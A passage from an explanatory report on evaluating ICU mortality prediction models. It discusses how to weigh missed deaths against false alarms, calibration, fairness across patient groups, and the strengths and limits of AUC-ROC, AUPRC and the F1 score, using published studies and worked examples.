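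Patients might choose a much higher ratio than their doctors' 1.9. Among patients with an order about resuscitation, most preferred not to be resuscitated once their predicted risk of dying within a year exceeded 10% to 15%. An alert at that level would have flagged more than half of all admissions. Taseen and Ethier thought patients would probably accept this but that it could give clinicians an unreasonable workload. So the 1.9 partly reflects the doctors' workload as well as how bad they thought each error was.

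The harm of a false positive also depends on whether the conversation it prompts replaces treatment or accompanies it. *Predicting mortality in patients diagnosed with advanced dementia* (Kaur, Kannapiran and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built to help a Singapore hospital refer patients to palliative care, which focuses on comfort and quality of life. Of 1,077 patients, 29.5% died within a year. At a threshold of 0.7, the model found 16% of those deaths, and 78% of the patients it flagged died within the year. At 0.3, it found 65% of the deaths, but only 51% of the flagged patients died within the year.

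Kaur and colleagues write that the right threshold depends on the acceptable ratio of errors, their effect on treatment, and the resources available. They point out that palliative care discussions can happen alongside treatment of the disease, and in that case the 0.3 threshold looks sensible. But they also describe a system in which high-risk patients receive palliative care while low-risk patients continue treatment of the disease. If a referral means giving up that treatment, half the patients flagged at 0.3 would give it up even though they were going to live more than a year.

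### Limiting life support

When doctors consider withdrawing a ventilator or withholding other life support, a false prediction of death can cause a death. Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, show how often such predictions can be wrong. They developed a model on 6,842 MIMIC-IV patients with strokes, head injuries or other serious neurological conditions, using data from the first 24 hours in the ICU. They tested it on 5,236 similar patients in the eICU database, 686 of whom died in hospital.

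The model had a recall of 72.8% and a specificity of 73.9% on the eICU patients, almost the same as Karim and colleagues' XGBoost model at a threshold of 0.10. Of the patients it flagged, 69.7% survived to leave hospital. These rates imply that it flagged about 500 patients who died and almost 1,200 who lived.

This performance may be acceptable for closer observation, because staff would assess a little over three patients for each one who died. Cheng and colleagues write that doctors must not treat a high predicted risk as proof that care is futile, or use it in isolation to justify a do-not-resuscitate order or the withdrawal of life support. They limit the model's possible role to prompting reassessment and identifying patients who may need closer observation. They also tested the model with decision curves, which weigh deaths flagged against false alarms at a range of thresholds. The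 curves looked favourable, but Cheng and colleagues caution that they leave out the harms of wrongly predicting that someone will die.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. At 0.50, XGBoost in the running example had a false positive rate (one minus specificity) of only 1.0%, yet almost half of the patients it flagged survived.

Cheng and colleagues could not distinguish patients who died after doctors withdrew life support from those who died despite full treatment. Their model may therefore have partly learned which patients doctors tended to withdraw support from, and withdrawing support because of its predictions could cause the deaths it predicted.

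#### The standard after cardiac arrest

Doctors already have detailed rules for predicting a poor outcome in ICU patients who remain unconscious after their heart has stopped and restarted. A poor outcome usually means death, a vegetative state or severe disability. Most deaths from brain injury in this group follow a decision to withdraw life support, so the accuracy of the prediction matters a great deal. *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025* (2025) says that a test for poor outcome should ideally have a false positive rate of zero. Because no single test is specific enough, it recommends combining several and predicting a poor outcome only when at least two unfavourable results agree.

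Two multicentre studies of the 2021 version of this approach found no false positives. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate was 1.2% in one study, mostly from central and northern Europe, and 3.4% in the other, from South Korea. The Korean result is especially useful because doctors there did not withdraw life support, so a pessimistic prediction could not cause the death that seemed to confirm it.

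Keeping false positives so rare results in low recall. According to a table in the review *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, most studies found no false positives when both the pupils and the corneas had stopped responding at 72 hours or later, but that sign identified only about 20% of patients with a poor outcome. The absence of a normal brain response to electrical stimulation of a nerve in the wrist identified about 30% to 65%, also with no false positives in most studies.

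Low recall can do harm too. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* warns of unnecessarily prolonged intensive care as well as premature withdrawal of life support. Prolonged care can be painful for patients and families, and it occupies a bed. But doctors who continue treatment can reconsider the next day, and they cannot reverse a death after withdrawal, which justifies missing many poor outcomes to avoid falsely predicting one.

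For blood markers of brain injury, the guideline writers accept a case for tolerating a false positive rate of 1% or 2%, because a test held to zero could identify too few patients to be useful. They add that doctors should trust such a result only when the other tests agree with it. An ICU mortality model produces a single number, which would need similar support from independent evidence before it could play any part in a decision to limit life support.

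### When the probability itself matters

Clinicians sometimes use a mortality risk without turning it into a flag. Roy and colleagues put calibration first for in-hospital mortality because they expect ICU doctors to read the probability directly when allocating resources or talking to families. If a model gives a 60% risk to a group of patients of whom 40% die, a doctor who repeats the figure to a family will mislead them, even if the model ranks patients perfectly and has excellent recall at some chosen threshold.

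A model can be well calibrated on average and still be seriously wrong in one part of the risk range. Roy and colleagues therefore also recommend reporting the largest gap between predicted and observed death rates in any risk band. In their tests on synthetic data, the largest gap averaged 0.34, about five times the average gap. Bands with few patients can have large gaps by chance, so a hospital should also check how many patients are in the band with the largest gap.

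This priority conflicts with Guo's approach, because rebalancing the training data tends to inflate predicted risks. Guo evaluates the mortality predictions on ranking, accuracy, precision and recall, but not calibration. DT-ICU might therefore work well as an alarm and still give families a misleading probability of death.

Calibration matters even more when officials or researchers compare hospitals. They typically add up the predicted risks of a hospital's patients to get an expected number of deaths, then divide the actual number by it. A ratio below 1 suggests that fewer patients died than expected. This calculation doesn't flag patients, so recall and false alarms play no part. Errors for individual patients can cancel out in the total unless the model consistently predicts risks that are too high or too low.

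If a model overestimates risk and predicts 1,282 deaths among the 10,320 test patients in the running example, 20% more than the 1,068 who died, the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.83. The hospital then appears to have prevented one death in six. If the model overestimates risk equally at every hospital, their ranking doesn't change. But if it overestimates risk for only one type of patient, the comparison is unfair, because hospitals that treat many such patients will look better than they are. Differences in hospice discharge can also distort the ratio.

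### When errors fall on some groups more than others

A model's overall error rates may hide large differences between groups of patients. Roy and colleagues measure the gaps between groups in recall and in false positive rate, and report the larger of the two. In sepsis warning, they worry most about the model missing more cases in one group, because those patients lose treatment time. In mortality prediction, they worry about the model overestimating one group's risk, because that could lead doctors to limit those patients' care too readily. They note that the intensity of end-of-life treatment already differs by race, so such errors could deepen an existing inequality.

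Inaccurate measurements are one possible cause. Roy and colleagues cite a finding by Sjoding and colleagues that pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. The model by Cheng and colleagues uses oxygen saturation as an input, so it could underestimate the risk of some Black patients. Cheng and colleagues checked its performance by age, sex, diagnosis and other factors, but did not report results by race.

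Error rates can differ between groups even when a model is perfectly calibrated for both. Suppose there are two groups of 200 patients, in which everyone has a true risk of either 0.30 or 0.10 and the model predicts it exactly. With a threshold of 0.20, the software flags only the patients at 0.30.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a risk of 0.30 | 100 | 50 |
| Patients with a risk of 0.10 | 100 | 150 |
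| Expected deaths | 40 | 30 |
| Expected deaths flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Recall | 75% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 21% |

The model misses half of the deaths in group B and a quarter of those in group A, even though every predicted probability is correct, because a larger share of group B's deaths occur among lower-risk patients. A hospital could equalise recall by using a lower threshold for group B, but it would then flag some patients in group B and not patients in group A with the same risk.

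Roy and colleagues tested both kinds of repair on 48 synthetic data sets. Recalibrating the model separately for each insurance group improved calibration in 33 of them but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in all 48. Because the data were synthetic, they can't show how large these effects would be in real hospitals, but the results do show that improving calibration may leave unequal errors in place. Separate thresholds also require the software to know which group each patient belongs to, which raises legal and ethical questions.

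### What clinicians say they would accept

The clearest stated preference concerns life support after cardiac arrest. The European guidelines cite a survey of 640 healthcare providers, in which 51% put the acceptable false positive rate at no more than 0.1% when withdrawing life support from patients who might otherwise recover. In the running example, that limit would allow about 9 false alarms among the 9,252 survivors, but XGBoost raised 91 even at a threshold of 0.50.

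Studies can hardly prove that a test meets such a strict limit. If a test makes no false predictions among *n* patients who recover, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3.7/*n*. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,700 patients who recovered, with no false predictions. The European study, whose upper end was 1.2%, would have needed about twelve times as many of these patients as it had.

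The survey answer is a limit on one kind of error, so it can't be used to weigh that error against the other. It doesn't show how many patients with a poor outcome the respondents would be willing to miss to stay below 0.1%. To find out, researchers would have to ask clinicians to choose between combinations of errors, such as 10 missed deaths with 100 false alarms or 5 missed deaths with 200 false alarms.

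No one appears to have asked ICU clinicians that question about mortality alarms in a survey or choice experiment. The 1.9 from Quebec is a poor substitute, because it comes from patients across two hospital sites, concerns death within a year and reflects the burden of a short conversation. A hospital planning to use a mortality model could ask its own staff the question separately for each action a flag might trigger. It should also ask patients and families, since they bear most of the harm from either mistake.

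## What does AUC-ROC show, and what does it leave out?

AUC-ROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It doesn't depend on the threshold a hospital chooses, on how many patients die, or on whether the predicted risks are accurate. That makes it useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how many deaths a model will flag or how many false alarms it will raise.

### A ROC curve for eight patients

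A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Suppose a model gives the risks below to eight patients, three of whom die in hospital. Each row shows the result of lowering the threshold just far enough to flag one more patient.

| Threshold | Newly flagged patient | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
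| 0.60 | Died | 1/3 | 0/5 | 1/1 |
| 0.40 | Survived | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 0.30 | Died | 2/3 | 1/5 | 2/3 |
| 0.20 | Survived | 2/3 | 2/5 | 2/4 |
| 0.15 | Survived | 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| 0.12 | Died | 3/3 | 3/5 | 3/6 |
| 0.08 | Survived | 3/3 | 4/5 | 3/7 |
| 0.05 | Survived | 3/3 | 5/5 | 3/8 |

The curve starts at the bottom left, where the model flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where it flags everyone. Each of the three deaths moves it up by a third, and each of the five survivors moves it right by a fifth. The area under the curve is therefore made up of one column per survivor, whose height is the share of deaths with a higher predicted risk than that survivor. The heights are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1 from left to right, and the area is their average, 11/15, or 0.73.

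Counting pairs gives the same answer. Three deaths and five survivors make 15 pairs, and in 11 of them the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. A pair with equal risks counts as half. The test set of Karim and colleagues has about 9.88 million such pairs, so XGBoost's AUC-ROC of 0.803 means it ordered about 7.93 million correctly and 1.95 million incorrectly.

### What can change while the AUC-ROC stays the same

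Any change to the predicted risks that keeps the patients in the same order leaves the AUC-ROC unchanged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not affect its AUC-ROC, but doctors who relied on them would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. Dividing the risks from Karim and colleagues' XGBoost model by 100 would likewise leave its AUC-ROC at 0.803, but no patient could have a risk above 0.01, so a threshold of 0.10 would miss all 1,068 deaths.

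AUC-ROC also does not show whether the decision threshold is poorly chosen. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 17,883 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV and compared several ways of making its errors more equal across patient groups. One method, which gave some training patients more weight than others, produced a model with high accuracy, a high AUC-ROC and almost no false alarms. But at a threshold of 0.50, its median recall was only about 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the patients' ethnicity, compared with roughly 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other methods. The model's high AUC-ROC means it still ranked patients well, so a lower threshold would probably have identified many of the deaths it missed.

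Prevalence doesn't affect the AUC-ROC either, as long as the kinds of patients who die and who survive stay the same. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated a weak, a moderate and a strong model on sets of 10,000 cases. They varied the ratio of positives to negatives from 1:1 to 1:99 and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each model's median AUC-ROC stayed the same at every ratio.

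That result depends on drawing the added negatives from the same distribution of scores. Hospitals often differ in how many easy cases they have. Suppose Karim and colleagues added 9,252 survivors so obviously well that XGBoost ranked them all below every patient who died. All the new pairs would be in the right order, so the AUC-ROC would rise from 0.803 to about 0.90. Yet at any threshold above the new patients' risks, the model would find the same deaths and raise the same number of false alarms. Two studies with different rules about short ICU stays can therefore report different AUC-ROCs for the same model.

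A mix of diagnoses can also inflate AUC-ROC. In eICU, 22.1% of patients with cardiac arrest died, compared with 0.7% of those with diabetic ketoacidosis. If a test set had equal numbers of both and a model gave each patient the average risk for their diagnosis, its AUC-ROC would be about 0.76. But the model could not distinguish between patients with the same diagnosis, so doctors, who already know the diagnosis, would learn nothing from it.

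### From the ROC curve to precision

The formula for precision given earlier is easier to read in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [recall / (1 − specificity)] × [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

The first bracket is the positive likelihood ratio, and both of its numbers come from a single point on the ROC curve. The second is the odds of death before anyone consults the model, which the curve doesn't show. Calculating the precision at any point on the curve therefore also requires the prevalence. In one of Richardson and colleagues' simulations, the same point corresponded to a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99.

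*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) applies this reasoning to scores that alert staff when patients on general wards are deteriorating. The C-statistic is another name for AUC-ROC. On those wards, about 2 patients deteriorate per 100 patient-days. At 99% recall and 99% specificity, the likelihood ratio is 99 and precision is about 0.67. If specificity falls to 96%, the ratio drops to about 25 and precision to 0.34. The point on the ROC curve moves right by only 3% of the plot's width, but precision falls by about half. At the running example's prevalence of 10.35%, the same change would lower precision from 0.92 to 0.74.

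They also describe an 18-year-old blood donor who received a letter saying her HIV screening test was positive. The test had a recall of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%. But only about 0.02% of women like her had HIV at the time, so her probability of being infected was only around 4%.

Radiologists face the same problem with software that searches scans. *ESR Essentials* (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, gives the example of an approved program that detects unsuspected blood clots in the lungs with a recall of 94% and a specificity of 95%. At a hospital where 3% of scans show such a clot, 63% of the program's alarms are false. Studies that companies submit to regulators often have a prevalence of around 50%, at which only about 5% of the program's alarms would be false.

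ICU deaths are more common than that, but the effect is still large. A mortality model in *STREAM*, a framework for monitoring ICU patients' physiological state, had an AUC-ROC of 0.863 after 8 hours and 0.932 with data from the whole stay. Its precision was only 18% to 28%, which the study attributes to the low prevalence of ICU death rather than poor performance. The likelihood ratios of 3.47 at 8 hours and 6.69 for the full stay support that explanation, because they would give a precision of about 29% and 44% at the prevalence of the running example. But staff in the hospitals studied would still have to assess roughly four to six flagged patients for each one who died.

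### Two warning scores

A model with a higher AUC-ROC can be worse at the thresholds a hospital would use. Romero-Brufau and colleagues show this with two invented warning scores, Red and Blue. They report 16 alerts a day per 100 patients for Red and 6 for Blue. The table recalculates these rates from each score's recall and precision, and two deteriorating patients per day.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
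| AUC-ROC | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 85% | 70% |
| Precision | 11% | 30% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 9 | 3 |
| Patients correctly flagged per day | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Alerts per day | 15.5 | 4.7 |

The figure for Red matches the published one, but Blue's should be about 4.7 instead of 6, so the difference in workload is bigger than in the article. Red raises more than three times as many alerts as Blue. It finds 0.3 more deteriorating patients a day, with about 35 extra false alarms for each additional patient.

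Red's higher recall doesn't explain its poor precision. Romero-Brufau and colleagues report that Red's precision is at most 11% at any threshold. If the hospital raised Red's threshold until its recall matched Blue's 70%, Red would still produce at least 12.7 alerts a day.

Red can have the larger area because the two ROC curves cross. At the thresholds in the table, Blue has a false positive rate of about 3% and Red about 14%. Blue's curve is higher at the left of the plot, where few survivors trigger alerts, and Red's is higher further right. But a large part of the area comes from thresholds that no ward would use. In the running example, XGBoost has a false positive rate of 27% at a threshold of 0.10, so thresholds below 0.10 take up the remaining 73% of the plot's width. At all those thresholds, the model would flag more than 32% of patients.

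Richardson and colleagues suggest calculating the area only up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 10%, when the curves cross. This keeps the measure independent of prevalence, and it would have revealed the difference between Red and Blue. Van Calster and colleagues object that a fixed limit isn't based on the harm each kind of error does, and that the partial area can no longer be interpreted simply in terms of pairs. The running example supports their objection. A limit of 10% would stop at about the threshold of 0.20, so a hospital considering 0.10 would be choosing its model from a part of the curve it did not plan to use.

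Romero-Brufau and colleagues would replace AUC-ROC with recall at each possible threshold, reported together with the precision, the number needed to evaluate or the expected rate of alerts. This advice suits a hospital that is about to install a score better than it suits researchers comparing models before anyone has decided how to use them. Those researchers don't yet have a threshold, and they still need some way to compare how well the models rank patients.

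### What AUPRC measures

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and AUPRC is the area under it. Researchers usually estimate this area with average precision. They lower the threshold just far enough to flag each patient who died, calculate the precision at each of those thresholds, and average the results. For the eight patients above, the precision at the three deaths is 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so the average precision is 0.72.

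A model that ranks patients at random has an AUC-ROC of about 0.5 at any prevalence, whereas its AUPRC is about equal to the prevalence. Karim and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.341 for XGBoost and 0.246 for logistic regression, against a prevalence of 0.1035. If someone randomly picked a patient from those who died and lowered XGBoost's threshold until it flagged that patient, on average about 34% of the flagged patients would have died.

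AUPRC can't be compared between hospitals with different death rates. ADNEX had an AUC-ROC of 0.91 and an AUPRC of 0.89 in a group of women, 49% of whom had malignant tumours. XGBoost's AUPRC is far lower, but if Karim and colleagues randomly discarded survivors until half of the test patients had died, it would rise to nearly 0.8 without the model being any better, by a rough calculation from the published recall and specificity. Richardson and colleagues tried to correct AUPRC for prevalence by subtracting prevalence, dividing by it and rescaling the result. None of these corrections worked, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each model's curve.

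### The claim that rare outcomes call for AUPRC

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is the better measure when the outcome is rare. *ESR Essentials* calls it "far more informative" than AUC-ROC at low prevalence, because the many true negatives can make AUC-ROC misleadingly high. *BiPETE* (2025), which presents a model for predicting alcohol and substance use disorders from health records, describes AUPRC as well suited to rare outcomes where missed cases have serious consequences. Karim and colleagues also describe it as particularly informative about the less frequent class.

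Richardson and colleagues trace the belief to a remark in a paper by Davis and Goadrich that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is much larger. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* later supported it with simulations of models at five levels of performance. Two of the simulated models had similar AUC-ROCs, but one was much better at placing true cases among its highest scores. The precision-recall curves show that difference, which matters if staff can assess only the few patients at the top of the list. The two ROC curves also differ visibly, so the difference is lost only when each curve is reduced to its area.

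In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better metric than AUC-ROC when outcomes are rare. They found 424 papers that made the claim, of which 167 cited no source and 135 cited only works that don't make it. The most frequently cited source argued that the precision-recall curve may be more informative for rare outcomes, but not that researchers should prefer the area under it. Klontzas and colleagues repeat the claim in *ESR Essentials*, although they cite McDermott and colleagues' paper in the same section.

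The complaint about true negatives is partly right. Adding the 9,252 obviously healthy survivors in the earlier example would raise the AUC-ROC to 0.90 but leave the AUPRC at 0.341, because none of them would rank above a patient who died. If the extra survivors were like the existing ones, the AUC-ROC would stay the same and the AUPRC would fall. A large number of patients whom any model could recognise as low risk therefore inflates the AUC-ROC, but low prevalence on its own does not.

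### Which errors each measure counts most

McDermott and colleagues' first theorem puts the two measures in the same form:

AUC-ROC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *p*) × E[FPR(*t*) / F(*t*)]

Here *t* is the risk the model gave a patient who died, and E is the average over patients who died. At a threshold of *t*, FPR(*t*) is the share of survivors flagged and F(*t*) is the share of all patients flagged. For the eight patients, the false positive rates at the three deaths are 0, 1/5 and 3/5. Subtracting their average, 4/15, from 1 gives the AUC-ROC of 11/15 again. Dividing each rate by the share of all patients flagged (1/8, 3/8 and 6/8) gives 0, 0.53 and 0.80, with an average of 0.44. Multiplying that average by 5/8, the share of patients who survived, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the AUPRC of 0.72.

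The only difference between AUPRC and AUC-ROC that depends on the model is that AUPRC divides the false positive rate by F(*t*), the share of patients flagged at threshold *t*. This share falls as the threshold rises, and XGBoost flags 32% of patients at a threshold of 0.10 but 1.8% at 0.50. The same reduction in the false positive rate therefore counts about 18 times as much towards AUPRC for a patient who died with a predicted risk of 0.50 as for one who died with a predicted risk of 0.10, whereas both count equally towards AUC-ROC.

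The second theorem concerns single mistakes in the ranking. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a survivor ranked immediately above a patient who died. Among the eight patients, this happens twice, with a survivor at a risk of 0.40 above a patient who died at 0.30, and a survivor at 0.15 above a patient who died at 0.12. Swapping the two risks in either pair corrects that mistake.

| | AUC-ROC | AUPRC |
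|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| After correcting the mistake at 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| After correcting the mistake at 0.15 and 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Correcting the order of two misranked patients improves AUC-ROC by the same amount whether their predicted risks are high or low. In this example, AUPRC improves more than three times as much when the correction is among the high risks. McDermott and colleagues prove that AUPRC always improves more for corrections at higher predicted risks, so a researcher who selects models by AUPRC will tend to choose those that order the highest-risk patients well.

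AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes at high scores, which is the wrong priority for a hospital that most fears missing a death. Suppose the hospital used a threshold of 0.14 to decide which of the eight patients to flag. Correcting the mistake among the low risks would flag the third patient who died instead of a survivor. Correcting the one among the high risks would not change who is flagged, because both patients are already above the threshold. McDermott and colleagues conclude that when false negatives do serious harm, the measure should give more weight to mistakes at low scores, and they recommend AUC-ROC over AUPRC. They prefer AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than missed cases and fairness between groups is not a concern, for example when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

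Their argument is stronger as a case against AUPRC for such a hospital than as a case for AUC-ROC, which doesn't give extra weight to low scores either. At any one threshold, a ranking mistake affects who is flagged only if it puts a survivor above the threshold and a patient who died below it. Once a hospital has chosen a threshold, recall and false alarms at that threshold measure those mistakes directly, so it needs neither AUPRC nor AUC-ROC.

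#### Patients in groups with few deaths

AUPRC's emphasis on high scores can also disadvantage groups with few deaths, because their patients rarely have high predicted risks. McDermott and colleagues prove that if one group's prevalence is low enough and the model is calibrated for that group, the correction to the ranking that most improves AUPRC will almost certainly be in the other group. They tested this on simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing whichever small change to the ranking most improved the chosen measure. Selecting by AUPRC favoured the group with more cases, and in one version it made the ranking worse for the other group. Selecting by AUC-ROC improved the ranking for both groups.

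The effect was milder on four real data sets, one of them from MIMIC. It grew with the difference in prevalence, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. Death rates can differ far more between ICU diagnoses, such as cardiac arrest and diabetic ketoacidosis, than prevalence did between the simulated groups, so the risk seems greater for comparisons between diagnoses than the results on real data suggest.

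A single AUC-ROC for the whole test set can also hide large differences between groups, so it does not prove that a model is fair. Al Noman and colleagues found an AUC-ROC of 0.946 among Black women with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and 0.774 among Black women in the "Other" insurance category. The second figure is based on only five deaths, so the true difference could be much smaller.

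### When AUC-ROC rises and AUPRC falls

*Block Diffusion for Longitudinal EHR* (Gupta, Placidi and colleagues, October 2026) shows how far the two measures can diverge for hospital mortality. It compares two models trained on MIMIC-IV to generate possible continuations of a patient's health record. The autoregressive model generates one event at a time, while the block diffusion model generates events in groups, of eight in the version below. Each model generated 20 futures per patient, and the predicted risk was the share that ended in death. The test set had 55,353 cases and 1,135 deaths, a prevalence of about 2%. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

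| | Autoregressive | Block diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | 0.844 | 0.883 |
| AUPRC | 0.306 | 0.204 |
| Deaths among the 100 highest risks | 74 | 47 |
| Deaths with a risk above zero | about 866 | about 1,107 |
| Survivors with a risk above zero | about 7,200 | about 33,000 |
| Total deaths predicted (1,135 occurred) | about 1,090 | about 5,280 |

The autoregressive model gave a risk of zero to 23.7% of the patients who died, tying them with a very large number of survivors. Block diffusion gave a risk of zero to only 2.5% of the patients who died. It therefore ranked many pairs of a death and a survivor more accurately, which raised the AUC-ROC. But it also gave high risks to more survivors, which reduced precision among the highest-ranked patients, where AUPRC is most sensitive.

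Neither measure is enough to decide which model a hospital should prefer. If staff can assess 100 patients, the autoregressive model finds 27 more patients who will die than block diffusion does. If they flag everyone with a predicted risk above zero, block diffusion finds about 241 more of these patients but raises about 25,800 more false alarms, or 107 for each extra death found. Few hospitals would accept that many false alarms, so block diffusion's higher AUC-ROC here comes mostly from thresholds with little practical use.

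Neither AUC-ROC nor AUPRC measures the error in the last row, where block diffusion predicted almost five times as many deaths as occurred. The autoregressive model's total was within about 5% of the actual number.

Gupta and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the two models' internal representations of the patients, and the classifiers had almost identical AUC-ROCs of 0.936 and 0.933. The models had apparently learned similar information about who would die. The differences in the table probably arose when the models used that information to simulate patients' futures.

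### The defence of AUC-ROC

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) assesses 32 measures. It includes AUC-ROC among those that every study should report and rejects others, including the F1 score. The defence of AUC-ROC is that it measures discrimination and was never meant to account for the harm that errors cause. Critics who call it misleading for rare outcomes are therefore faulting it for leaving out that harm, and missing a rare outcome is not necessarily very harmful.

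Van Calster and colleagues accept that AUC-ROC is an incomplete measure, and point out that there is no value above which a model becomes useful, whether the outcome is rare or common. An AUC-ROC of 0.80 may be high enough for deciding who gets an extra blood test but far too low for a decision about life support. They want researchers to report it with a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted risks among patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical utility, which weighs false positives against false negatives at a threshold chosen on medical grounds.

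Their main objection to AUPRC is that it mixes discrimination with an unstated judgement about how harmful each error is. It leaves out true negatives, the survivors the model correctly does not flag. The number of irrelevant pages a search engine leaves out doesn't matter to its users, but sparing a survivor an unnecessary intervention is a benefit. AUPRC thus gives some errors more weight than others, and the weights come from the model's own distribution of scores rather than from doctors' or patients' views about harm.

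Romero-Brufau and colleagues call AUC-ROC uninformative, which seems to contradict this defence, but they are judging scores that a hospital is about to install. Both papers agree that AUC-ROC cannot justify using a model on a ward. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports a competition to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. It takes a similar position, concluding that neither AUC-ROC nor AUPRC is always preferable and that neither measures the workload that false positives create.

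How well a model ranks patients still limits what any threshold can achieve, as the earlier comparison of XGBoost with logistic regression showed. XGBoost's AUC-ROC was 0.074 higher than logistic regression's, but only 0.005 higher than LightGBM's. The smaller difference was still statistically significant because the test set was large and both models made predictions for the same patients. A hospital choosing between XGBoost and LightGBM would be better off comparing their recall and false alarms at the threshold it planned to use.

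## What does the F1 score assume about the cost of a missed death?

A hospital that sets its threshold to maximize the F1 score is weighing missed deaths against false alarms in a ratio that no one there chose. For the XGBoost model of Karim and colleagues, maximizing F1 treats one missed death as being as bad as about four false alarms. That number would be lower for a better model, even with the same patients.

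The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Researchers often use it for rare outcomes because a model that flags nobody scores zero on F1 but can still have high accuracy.

### F1 in counts

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write the score in terms of the two-by-two table:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

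At a threshold of 0.20, XGBoost flagged 464 deaths (TP), raised 935 false alarms (FP) and missed 604 deaths (FN), so its F1 is 928/2,467, or 0.376.

The F1 formula includes false alarms but not the survivors whom the model correctly left unflagged. This prevents obviously healthy survivors from inflating the score. Adding the 9,252 such survivors from the earlier example would raise accuracy at the 0.20 threshold from 85% to 92% but leave F1 at 0.376. The disadvantage is that the score depends on which outcome researchers call positive. With survival as the positive outcome, the same flags would give an F1 of 0.915.

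The bottom of the fraction equals the number of patients flagged plus the number who died, which makes F1 easier to analyse:

F1 = 2 × deaths flagged / (patients flagged + patients who died)

F1 is an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall, but the weights depend on the classifier, according to a result by Hand and Christen cited in Sumpter (2026), *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*. The weight on precision is the number of patients flagged divided by the sum of the number flagged and the number who died. For XGBoost, it is 15% at a threshold of 0.50, 57% at 0.20 and 76% at 0.10. Two models that flag different numbers of patients therefore get F1 scores with different weights.

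### Why the best threshold is half the best F1

Suppose a model's risks are calibrated and a hospital is deciding whether to flag one more patient, whose risk of death is *s*. Flagging the patient adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction whatever happens. It adds 2 to the top if the patient dies and nothing if the patient survives, which is 2*s* on average. Adding 2*s* to the top and 1 to the bottom raises the fraction only if 2*s* is larger than the current F1. The hospital should therefore keep lowering the threshold until the next patient's risk is half the F1 score. At that point F1 is at its maximum:

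best threshold = best F1 / 2

Lipton and colleagues proved that, for a calibrated model, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. They also proved a more general version for scores that are not probabilities. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold for a calibrated model is never above 0.50.

The running example fits the rule. XGBoost's F1 was 0.154 at a threshold of 0.50, 0.376 at 0.20 and 0.355 at 0.10. Half of 0.376 is 0.188, or 18.8%. About 30% of the patients with predicted risks between 0.20 and 0.50 died, which is above 18.8%, so flagging them raised F1. Flagging the patients between 0.10 and 0.20 lowered it because only 16% of them died.

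The rule also gives the ratio of the cost of a missed death to the cost of a false alarm. Of 100 patients with a risk of 0.19, about 19 will die and 81 will survive. If 0.19 is the best threshold, flagging these patients leaves F1 unchanged, so the 81 false alarms cancel out the 19 flagged deaths, or about 4.3 false alarms per death. In general, the ratio is (2 / best F1) − 1.

| Best F1 a model can reach | Threshold that gives it | False alarms equal to one missed death |
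|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 4.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

Flagging one more death raises F1 by more than one more false alarm lowers it. FP and FN have the same weight in the formula, but flagging a death that would have been missed also increases TP, which is in the numerator.

Lipton and colleagues contrast F1 with ordinary cost-based decisions, in which the threshold depends only on how bad each error is. With F1, whether a patient gets a flag also depends on the other patients. In their example, someone with a probability of 0.10 gets a flag if everyone else in the group has a lower probability. If everyone else in a large group is at 0.50, the best F1 is about 2/3, the threshold rises to 1/3, and the same person gets no flag.

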